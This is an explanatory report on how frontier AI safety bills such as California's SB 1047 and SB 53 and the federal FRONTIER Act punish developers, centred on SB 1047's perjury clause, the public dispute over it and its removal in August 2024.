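# Criminal penalties in frontier AI safety bills: what was proposed, what was removed and what replaced it

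## Frontier AI safety bills and the ways a law can punish

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that places safety duties on the companies building the most capable general AI models. Legislators call these frontier models and usually define them by the amount of computation used to train them. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and the heavier duties in many bills apply only to "large" developers, defined by revenue. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have written such bills since 2024.

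The bills have similar requirements but differ considerably in how they punish a company that breaks the rules or lies about following them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made some false safety certifications a crime, but legislators removed that clause in August 2024. The state laws that followed rely mainly on civil penalties, which carry fines but no prison time. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed prison terms again.

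### What developers have to do

California's second attempt became law and contains most of the usual duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and limiting those risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

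The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model works) from theft. The statute lets the company choose its own tests, so in effect the state enforces commitments that the company wrote itself.

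Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its own models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework.

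SB 1047 would have required developers to submit a yearly certification of compliance, a signed statement to the government that they had met their legal safety duties. The April text of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign it under penalty of perjury.

Audits are a newer addition. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and its California and New York counterparts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The very largest would also need a government-licensed organisation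 to judge whether the framework was good enough. Audits matter for punishment because they let an outsider see the test records. Without an audit, the government depends on whistleblowers and on what the company chooses to report.

### Four kinds of sanction

Legislators can back these duties with four main sanctions, and a single bill may combine several.

A crime is an offence that the government prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or, for a human being, prison. A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker pays to the state after a civil case, without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Damages are money for people who have suffered a loss. The government may sue for damages on the victims' behalf, or a private right of action may let injured people sue under the statute themselves. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls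 out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

A law that creates no crimes can still lead to jail, because a judge can punish a person who disobeys an injunction with fines or imprisonment for contempt of court. But the government has to win the injunction first, and the company then has a clear order that it can still obey.

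The bills also differ in when the government may act. Pre-harm enforcement is government action against a breach of a safety duty before anyone has been hurt. SB 53 works this way for most of its duties, since a missing report or a false statement is a violation as soon as it happens. Post-harm enforcement is possible only once harm has happened or, in some bills, is imminent. Damages are always post-harm because they require a victim. SB 1047 mixed the two approaches. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, the state could ask a court for an injunction, damages or the full shutdown of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee listed the civil penalty separately, without that condition.

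### Crime and civil penalty compared

Only a public prosecutor can bring a criminal case. The Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes. In California, the 58 elected county district attorneys bring most prosecutions, so they would have a role in enforcing any new state crime. For civil penalties, the statute names who can seek them. Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who has opted in to receive developers' reports.

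Criminal and civil cases also follow different procedures. Criminal investigators can ask a judge for a search warrant and put witnesses before a grand jury, while civil enforcers mostly use subpoenas and document requests. Criminal defendants get more protections, including a unanimous jury and the right to stay silent without the jury holding it against them. In a federal civil case, the jury may draw conclusions from a defendant's silence. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in either kind of case.

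Criminal and civil cases also have different standards of proof. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the normal civil standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. SB 53 uses the civil standard in its whistleblower section, where an employee must show that a protected report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The difference between standards matters more than usual in this field because the evidence will often be test logs and internal messages that experts can interpret in more than one way.

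Crimes usually also require proof of a mental state, meaning what the person knew or intended, while civil penalties often do not. SB 53's false-statement provision covers materially false statements whether or not the speaker knew they were false, and exempts only those that were both reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore face a civil penalty for a careless falsehood. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements in transparency reports is an exception, since it carries a civil sanction but covers only statements a developer makes "knowingly". Under the same bill, any violation of an emergency order to halt a model would bring a civil penalty, and a wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison.

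For people inside a company, the choice of penalty matters most in deciding who can be punished. American prosecutors can charge companies as well as people, and courts can generally hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. A company cannot go to prison, but a criminal statute can also threaten individuals with it. The penalty in SB 53 falls on the large frontier developer, so an executive who approved a false report would owe nothing under it. The FRONTIER Act's criminal clause covers anyone who wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation of an emergency order, which would include a chief executive who told the engineers to ignore it.

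A financial penalty, unlike a prison sentence, can also be passed on to someone else. When a company pays a civil penalty, its shareholders bear the cost. Many insurance policies exclude fines and penalties, and California law bars insurers from covering losses that the insured caused wilfully, though policies for directors and officers often pay for lawyers until a final finding of guilt. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company reimburse an officer even for a criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful, so an officer who knowingly lied to the government would not qualify.

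A conviction also has effects beyond the sentence. A person convicted of a felony loses the right under federal law to own a gun, and a non-citizen may face deportation, which matters in an industry that recruits researchers from all over the world. Federal agencies can bar a company from government contracts if it is convicted of making false statements, though a civil judgment for the same conduct can be enough. People who later sue over the same events can often rely on the conviction instead of proving the facts again. Paying a civil penalty first does not normally protect against prosecution. The US Supreme Court held in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) that civil penalties did not prevent a later prosecution for the same conduct.

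### One breach, two kinds of case

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to having outside biologists test, before each release, whether the new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company moves up a launch, the biologists are busy, and nobody runs the test. The company still describes the test as complete in the transparency report it publishes with the model. So far nobody has been harmed.

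Under SB 53 the company has committed two breaches. It failed to follow its own framework, and it falsely stated that it had followed it. The attorney general only has to show that, more likely than not, the test never took place and the report claimed that it had. It matters less which employee knew what. The company might answer that it reasonably believed forged results from a contractor. That could defeat the false-statement claim, but the good-faith exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework.

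If a law also requires the head of safety to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, the prosecutor has to charge an individual and prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she knew the test had not happened when she signed. The case is strong if a colleague had emailed her to say so. If she relied on a dashboard that a team leader had wrongly marked as finished, the case against her fails, and the perjury rule does not cover the team leader, who signed nothing. When responsibility is spread across a large organisation, a crime is hard to prove, while a civil penalty is fairly easy to impose. However, the company can weigh a civil penalty against the value of launching a month early, and the head of safety is much less likely to risk prison for an earlier launch.

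Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply with its framework, which here would mean running the test. Damages are no use yet, because there is nobody to compensate. If the law allowed only post-harm enforcement, the government would have to show that the untested model posed an imminent danger, and the skipped test is the one most likely to have produced that evidence.

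### Lying, neglect and defiance

The example combines lying about safety with neglecting it, which a bill can treat separately. A third possible offence is defying a government order. Each raises its own problems of proof, and legislators have attached criminal penalties to all three.

An investigator can check a report for lies by comparing it with the test records, and existing law already punishes many false statements to the government. SB 1047's perjury clause would have punished this kind of lying.

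Neglect is harder to define, because somebody has to decide how much care was enough. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by holding each developer to its own framework, but that rewards vague promises, which are difficult to break. The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would instead set a general standard of care. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. "Had reason to know" is a low mental-state requirement for a crime.

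Defiance is the easiest of the three to prove. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would have to name the developer and the model, describe the restrictions and set a timeline for compliance, so a company that ignored it would struggle to claim it had misunderstood. The dispute would more likely be over whether the order was justified and who should have the power to issue it. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, while a rival draft from Anthropic would leave the decision to a federal judge, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

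The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, doesn't exactly fit any of these descriptions because it would punish building artificial superintelligence, however honest and careful the developer. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* gives the maximum sentence as 20 years.

### The bills by date

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA. LegiScan's entry for the FRONTIER Act, *US HB9925*, shows the bill waiting in a House committee.

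| Bill | Date | Fate | Contains a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 2024 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | At first; legislators removed it in August 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 2025 | Law; governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 2025 | Law | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 2026 | Legislature passed it | No |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | July 2026 | Pending in committee | Yes |
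| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | September 2026 | Sponsors announced it; not passed | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | October 2026 | Sponsors announced it; not passed | Yes |

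## The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 relied on the existing crime of perjury and never defined a crime of its own. It required developers to make certain statements to the state "under penalty of perjury". California prosecutors can charge anyone who knowingly lies in a statement carrying that phrase, so legislators could widen or narrow the bill's criminal reach by adding or deleting it. They amended the bill about ten times in 2024, and the perjury clause was at its widest between mid-April and mid-June, when it covered three certifications.

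### What developers had to certify in June 2024

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to send their certifications to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would review them, publish summaries and advise the attorney general on possible violations.

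Most of what a developer had to certify depended on whether its model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could enable mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes the model committed on its own. The definition also covered threats of similar gravity. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts gave the model further training, known as fine-tuning, to bring it out.

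Before training started, a developer could decide that a planned model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Most of the bill did not apply to an exempt model, including the duties to write a safety framework, test the finished model and certify compliance every year. To qualify, the developer had to be able to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. It also had to expect the model to score lower on relevant benchmarks than another model that was already exempt or "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, and to be no more capable in general than that other model. The developer then had to send the Division a certification, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for its decision.

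The signer of this pre-training certification could state facts about the comparison model, such as its scores, but she could only make predictions about the new model, because it did not exist yet. Those predictions had to account for what other people might later do to the model. The June text referred to the benchmarks relevant to the definition of a covered model, but the same round of amendments had deleted the only mention of benchmarks from that definition. The Division had until July 2026 to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption. Until it did, a signer would have been swearing to expected scores on tests that the bill did not identify.

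A developer that had not claimed the exemption in advance had to test its model after training to find out whether the exemption applied. It then had to certify, again under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the section of the bill containing its safety duties. The certification had to include the basis for the developer's decision about the exemption and the specific methods and results of the tests. It was due within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model's release. An investigator could check the methods and results against the test logs, but whether the tests were good enough to rule out a hazardous capability is a judgment.

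Developers of non-exempt models also owed the yearly certification, the only one of the three that the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. For the other certifications, the company could choose who signed. The annual certification had to describe:

- the nature and size of the hazardous capabilities that the model had or "may reasonably possess", and the outcome of the tests;
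- the risk that following the safety framework would still not be enough to prevent harm;
- anything else that the Division asked for and considered useful.

The officer also had to certify, with a single signature, compliance with the whole list of safety duties. Some were easy to check, such as giving the Division a copy of the safety framework, reviewing it every year and putting senior staff in charge of it. Others depended on judgment, such as the developer's duties to put "reasonable safeguards" in place, hold back any model that still posed an "unreasonable risk", and take any other reasonably necessary measures.

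| Certification | Facts | Judgments | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Scores and exempt status of the comparison model | Whether the comparison model manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities; how much margin of safety was reasonable | How capable the new model would be; what others could later make it do |
| Post-testing | Which tests the developer ran, how it ran them and what they found | Whether the tests were sufficient; whether the exemption applied | Whether later modification would bring out a hazardous capability |
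| Annual | Test outcomes; whether the developer had reviewed and shared its framework | Whether its safeguards were reasonable; whether any remaining risk was unreasonable | How likely it was that the framework would fail to prevent harm |

### Good-faith errors over the exemption

Under the bill, a developer that made a "good faith error" about the exemption could still be treated as having complied with the exemption rules. The developer had to report the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the duties for non-exempt models. The introduced bill had no such rule, but the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the amended version published on 8 April, included it.

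The bill also treated an exemption as unreasonable if the developer had failed to consider reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if someone on a specified list had identified it by the time the model was released. The list included other developers of comparable models, the Division, the federal standards agency NIST, and independent testing organisations that the Division or NIST had cited. A developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption still owed all the ordinary duties. A good-faith error that the developer reported in time did not count as unreasonable.

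The protection's 30-day period ran from the end of training, and a developer might easily discover a mistake after it had ended. An exempt developer did not have to run the capability tests most likely to reveal the mistake, so it might learn of the mistake only when users found it months after release. The protection also did not cover errors in the post-testing or annual certifications.

The rule on honest errors treated the developer as having complied with one part of SB 1047, and it did not mention the Penal Code. It was mainly useful as a defence against civil penalties. It offered little extra protection against a perjury charge, because an honest error is not perjury.

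### How the perjury clause grew and shrank

As introduced on 7 February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied the penalty of perjury only to the pre-training certification. That version called the exemption a "positive safety determination", which required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The post-testing and annual certifications were signed statements with no mention of perjury.

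The official summary at the front of the bill described the annual certification and then stated, in the next sentence, that the bill expanded the crime of perjury. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably have concluded that the perjury clause covered the annual certification, when it actually covered the pre-training one. The mismatch remained on 8 April.

On 16 April the California Legislature amended the bill to require that all three certifications be made under penalty of perjury. This was the largest expansion of criminal liability in the bill's history, because the requirement now covered a chief technology officer's yearly account of the company's safety work.

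The June amendments kept all three certifications but made the pre-training claim easier to sign truthfully. They replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance" and added a definition under which this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The post-testing certification, however, had become broader by then. In April a developer had to submit it only after deciding that the exemption applied. In June the requirement followed a decision on whether the exemption applied, which suggests that developers had to certify either way.

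Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. It pointed out that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It also argued that if models above a certain size are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them entirely. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had called the exemption a catch-22 because a company needs to train a model to test it. The Chamber also claimed that this stopped companies from training frontier models at all. That was wrong, because a developer could still train a model without the exemption if it met the ordinary duties first. But the Chamber was right that, to claim the exemption, people had to swear to something they could not yet know.

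The committee's text left two certifications under penalty of perjury, one due within 30 days of a model's first release and the other due every year. The committee added a requirement that the officer signing the annual certification describe how she had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the tests behind the certification and the contact details of any outsiders she had relied on. From 2028, she would also have to attach a certificate from an accredited auditor. The committee dropped the good-faith rule along with the exemption.

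The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June and 3 July, and both versions kept the perjury language. Amendments on 19 August removed that language and left civil penalties in its place. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August, according to the enrolled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

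| Version (2024) | Pre-training certification | Certification after testing or release | Annual certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| 8 April | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| 16 April | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury |
| 5 June | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury |
| 18 June, committee's proposal | Abolished | Perjury | Perjury |
| 19 August | Abolished | No perjury | No perjury |

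### California's law of perjury

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person commits perjury if she wilfully states as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter that she knows to be false. Judges explain the crime to juries with a standard instruction, CALCRIM No. 2640. For a signed certification, the prosecutor must prove that:

1. the defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, in a situation where state law allows this;
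2. she wilfully stated that information was true although she knew it was false;
3. the information was material;
4. she knew that she was making the statement under penalty of perjury;
5. she intended to certify falsely;
6. she signed the certification and delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true.

Under section 7 of California's Penal Code, a person acts "wilfully" if she acts on purpose, even if she does not intend to break the law, hurt anyone or gain anything. An officer who lies therefore acts wilfully, whether she does it to protect a launch date or to spare a colleague embarrassment.

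Information is material if it would probably influence the outcome of the proceeding in which the person gives it. It does not have to change the outcome, and under section 123 it is no defence that the person did not realise it mattered. For SB 1047, the relevant proceeding would presumably have been the Division's review. A false result on a bioweapons test would probably be material, but the wrong date for a meeting about the test probably would not. The jury decides whether a false statement is material. In *People v. Hedgecock* (1990), the California Supreme Court threw out perjury convictions against Roger Hedgecock, a former mayor of San Diego, because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the false statements on his financial disclosure forms were material. Those forms were fairly similar to SB 1047's certifications, since both were disclosures to the government that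 an official or officer had to sign.

Knowledge is usually the hardest element to prove. Under the standard jury instruction, a defendant who actually believed her statement is not guilty, even if she was mistaken. But under section 125, stating something without qualification when you don't know whether it is true is equivalent to stating something you know to be false. The two rules are consistent if section 125 covers people who have no belief either way. Someone who honestly believes a false statement without checking it is still not guilty.

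Under an unusual rule of evidence, prosecutors also cannot prove that a statement was false with one witness's testimony alone. A whistleblower's word would need support from other evidence, such as test logs. If a document contains several alleged lies, the jurors must all agree on at least one particular statement that was false. A misleading but literally true statement is not perjury. The US Supreme Court established this for federal perjury in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), and California courts have followed it.

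The Penal Code has no special rule for opinions. Under the traditional view, a person who swears to an opinion she does not hold has lied about a fact, namely what she thinks, so she can be guilty of perjury. An honest opinion is not perjury even if it is wrong. In practice, prosecutors need evidence of what the person thought, such as a private message that contradicts the sworn opinion.

Perjury is a felony with a sentence of two, three or four years, which most people serve in a county jail rather than a state prison. A judge can grant probation instead, and can also impose a fine of up to $10,000. Under section 127, a person who deliberately gets someone else to commit perjury faces the same sentence. SB 1047 let companies choose who signed most certifications, but a chief executive could not have escaped liability by getting a junior employee to sign a statement that they both knew was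 false. The state has four years to prosecute after the crime is discovered, so a false certification could have led to charges long after the model's release.

There do not seem to be reliable figures on how often California charges perjury. The state's annual arrest statistics group it with other miscellaneous felonies. Lawyers generally regard prosecutions as rare compared with how often people lie under oath. Many of the cases that reach court involve routine government forms, such as applications for welfare benefits or driving licences, where it is easy to show that the applicant knowingly gave a false answer.

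### Four invented certifications

The following cases assume that the June version of SB 1047 had become law.

Suppose the head of research at a large developer certifies in January that a planned model qualifies for the limited duty exemption. She reasons that an earlier exempt model did badly on virology tests and that the new one will have similar training data. When training finishes in May, the model turns out to be far better at virology than anyone at the company expected. She did not commit perjury, because the crime depends on what she knew when she submitted the certification, and she believed it was true. The company has 30 days to report the error and must stop operating the model until it complies with the ordinary duties. If it hides the error instead, it loses the good-faith protection and risks a civil penalty, but her January certification is still not perjury.

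It is less clear whether a careless signer commits perjury. For example, a chief technology officer might sign the annual certification that the company ran every test in its framework without reading the test reports, when his team had skipped a test. If he assumed that his staff had done their jobs, he believed the statement, which is a defence even if he had no good reason to believe it. If he had no idea whether the tests had happened, section 125 treats his unqualified statement as one he knew to be false. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did not believe the statement, which would be difficult if he said he trusted his team. He could also have protected himself by writing that the statement was based on reports from his staff.

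The committee's amendment would have changed this case. If the officer had to describe the materials he had reviewed, and he listed reports he had never opened, he would have made a false statement about his own conduct and could hardly claim to have been mistaken. Requiring signers to describe how they checked makes carelessness easier to punish without changing the law of perjury, because a careless signer has to either admit that he did not check or lie about it.

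A false test result is the simplest case. Suppose a model helps testers complete eight of the ten steps needed to produce a dangerous pathogen, and the safety director reports in the post-testing certification that it helped with only two. She has seen the real result, so she knows the statement is false. She also knows that she is signing under penalty of perjury and that the Division will read the certification. The number is material because it would probably influence the Division's view of whether the company had complied. The test logs can corroborate the testimony of a colleague who watched the tests. If she had instead reported an accurate but flattering result from an early round of testing and made clear which round it came from, the literal-truth rule might have protected her from a perjury conviction. She would still have broken the duty to include the results, which could bring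 a civil penalty.

Perjury would be hardest to prove when the certified statement is a forecast. For example, a lead scientist might certify before training that the company can provide reasonable assurance that its next model will not come close to having a hazardous capability, and write to a friend the same week that she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it will. Nobody could show that the forecast was false when she made it, because the model did not exist. The prosecutor would have to argue that she lied about her own assessment, and that nobody who sees a 40 per cent chance of danger can think she has reasonable assurance of safety.

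She could point out that the bill did not require certainty for reasonable assurance and did not say how much doubt was too much. A 5 per cent chance might be compatible with it, while 40 per cent looks too high. She could also argue that the certification described the company's evidence rather than her personal hunch, and that her colleagues had reviewed the same evidence and disagreed with her. A prosecutor would probably look for a clearer false statement in the same document, such as a claim that the company's internal forecasts were unanimous. Whether the model eventually turned out to be safe would make no legal difference, but a prosecutor would be much less likely to bring the case if it did.

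## The claim that SB 1047 would jail developers, and the removal of the clause

In June 2024, Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young start-ups, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. More than 140 AI start-up founders signed the letter. In a passage that appears in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento*, the firm argued that the people who misuse a language model should be responsible, since developers cannot predict every use. It claimed that under the perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

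### Variants of the claim

Other opponents made similar claims. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* argued that, under the limited duty exemption, developers would have to guarantee before training began that nobody could misuse their models, and that this could expose them to criminal liability for things beyond their control. Brookings's *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) collected several such claims. The most extreme was that the Frontier Model Division would have police powers to "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". The Division would have had no power to arrest or charge anyone.

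The technology trade group Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the threat of perjury would drive developers out of the state. It claimed that developers would have to imagine every harm that anyone might cause with any app built on their model, and could face a perjury charge if they failed. It borrowed an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, written as if from the IT director of a wastewater plant, and uses it to steal passwords. Ball wrote that the chatbot's developers "might be investigated for perjury", which he compared to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

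The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website against the bill with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm made a milder claim about prison than Y Combinator did, saying that the bill would impose civil "and in some cases criminal" liability on developers.

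Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made a more careful argument in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024). The certification that the bill required from companies had to describe the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, but Ng argued that leading researchers did not know what those harms were. Some developers also had to protect their models in ways "appropriate" to the risk from sophisticated attackers, and researchers disagreed about what that meant. Ng asked how anyone could declare under penalty of perjury that they had met such requirements. He expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to hold back new products. He also worried that an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury, years later, that safeguards which had seemed reasonable at the time were not.

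### Wiener's reply

On 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, as a person might on a tax return or a driving licence application, and does not include honest mistakes, harm caused by a model or wrong predictions about its performance. He also objected to Andreessen Horowitz's wording, writing that the bill did not apply to start-ups and that its criminal liability was "limited to people who intentionally lie to the government".

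A month later, on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long reply signed by its chief legal officer. The firm argued that company officers would have to judge which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution if they left out a dire consequence, however unlikely. It said the fear of prosecution would discourage people from developing AI in California. It did not defend the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

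The firm also disputed Wiener's account of the law, arguing that perjury requires wilfulness, a lower standard than intention that means being willing to do the act and knowing the facts. This makes little difference here, because a perjury conviction also requires an intention to certify falsely.

### Where the claim was false

Y Combinator's claim was false. Failing to anticipate misuse is not a statement, so it cannot be perjury. An officer who had certified honestly would have had a defence even if a terrorist later misused the model in a way she had not anticipated.

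The claim also suggested the wrong people were at risk. In ordinary speech a developer is a programmer, but the bill used the word for the company that trains the model. Most programmers at such a company would never have signed a certification. The people at risk were the officer who signed a false one and anyone who knowingly got the officer to sign it.

Ball's example has a similar problem, because the hacker's email would have mattered to a perjury case only if someone at the company had lied to the state about what the model could do. The theft of a few passwords would also have fallen far below the bill's threshold for harm unless it led to enormous damage. A closer comparison would be prosecuting a Ford executive for signing a crash-test report he knew to be false.

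Ng conflated civil liability with perjury. A jury in a civil case might well decide years later that a company's safeguards had been unreasonable, and that could cost the company money. In a perjury trial, the jury would have to decide what the officer believed when she signed. Ng correctly suggested that relying on expert advice would help show that she had not meant to lie.

Opponents had a slightly stronger case when they said the bill would affect start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a June text that also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations, and the committee listed no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. The bill placed its duties only on those who did enough training or fine-tuning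 to count as developers. But the firm also noted that some of its start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, so whether the bill covered start-ups depended partly on whether a company with that much money still counts as one.

The newsletter From the New World, which opposed the bill, quoted a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that the expansion of perjury would cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. That would probably pay for no more than a few years of custody in total across the state, which gives a rough idea of how many people legislators expected to go to jail.

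Wiener's reply was slightly too reassuring. An officer could also have been at risk if she swore to test results with no idea whether the tests had happened, or to a forecast she did not believe.

### The objection that survives

The strongest argument against the clause concerned uncertainty, and Wiener's comparison with tax returns does not answer it. People filling in a tax return or licence application mostly state facts they know better than anyone else. SB 1047 would have required officers to assess dangers that nobody had an agreed way to measure and, as Andreessen Horowitz complained, gave them little guidance on what counted as "reasonable assurance".

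An officer could have dealt with much of this by stating her doubts. For example, she could easily have sworn truthfully that the company had tested for three kinds of biological misuse but not a fourth, and that outside experts disagreed about the results. But she could not hedge everything, because the company also had to provide the assessment and might owe a civil penalty if it said too little.

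Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would instead tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making the certifications less informative. The firm cited research by Joost Impink and colleagues on financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This worry seems fair, although the civil penalties would have given lawyers much the same incentive even without the threat of perjury.

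The firm also suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, particularly where it imposed criminal penalties. That argument looks weaker, because the US Supreme Court observed in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a knowledge requirement can make a vague law less unfair. Perjury has such a requirement, so an officer who sincerely misunderstood "reasonable assurance" would have had a defence.

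An investigation can harm even a person with a good defence. Police may search her office and home, a grand jury may question her colleagues, and she will probably need her own lawyer because the company's interests may differ from hers. An investigation would be most likely just after a disaster, when the public wanted someone to blame and the state had a signed document describing the risk as small. Ball's "might be investigated" was therefore more defensible than Y Combinator's "could go to jail".

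Prosecutors would also have had some discretion over whom to pursue, and any district attorney could have charged a perjury committed in their county. An officer at a San Francisco company might have had to worry about the district attorney there and perhaps the one in Sacramento, where the state would probably have received the certification. Brookings noted the concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. In California, a judge or grand jury must find enough evidence before a felony trial, but that safeguard protects people from weak prosecutions better than from investigations.

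The Legislature could have addressed most of this objection without deleting the clause. It could have limited the penalty of perjury to facts, such as which tests the company ran and the results, and asked for forecasts in a separate unsworn document. It could also have required the attorney general's consent before any prosecution.

### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides on together, on 7 August. On 15 August it approved SB 1047 with amendments by 11 votes to 3, according to LegiPlex. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that Wiener had removed the perjury penalty, and that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. The amended text followed on 19 August.

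Wiener's office explained the removal by saying that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. The first reason is political, because a clause can be sound and still be misrepresented. Neither reason implies that the clause would have been unfair to the officers who had to sign.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments replaced the certifications of compliance with "statements of compliance", which were not made under penalty of perjury. Companies would send them to the attorney general, since the amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. According to the overview, the bill would create no new criminal liability, and existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies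 would apply to the statements.

However, auditors became liable for a new civil penalty, which the attorney general could seek if they knowingly made a material misrepresentation in an audit report. That conduct is close to the definition of perjury, but the civil penalty had a lower standard of proof and no prison term. Fines were up to $50,000 for a first violation, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

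The attorney general would also have been better able to discover a lie. Under the final text from the California Legislature, companies would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the attorney general the full safety framework and audit report on request. They would also have had to keep both documents for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

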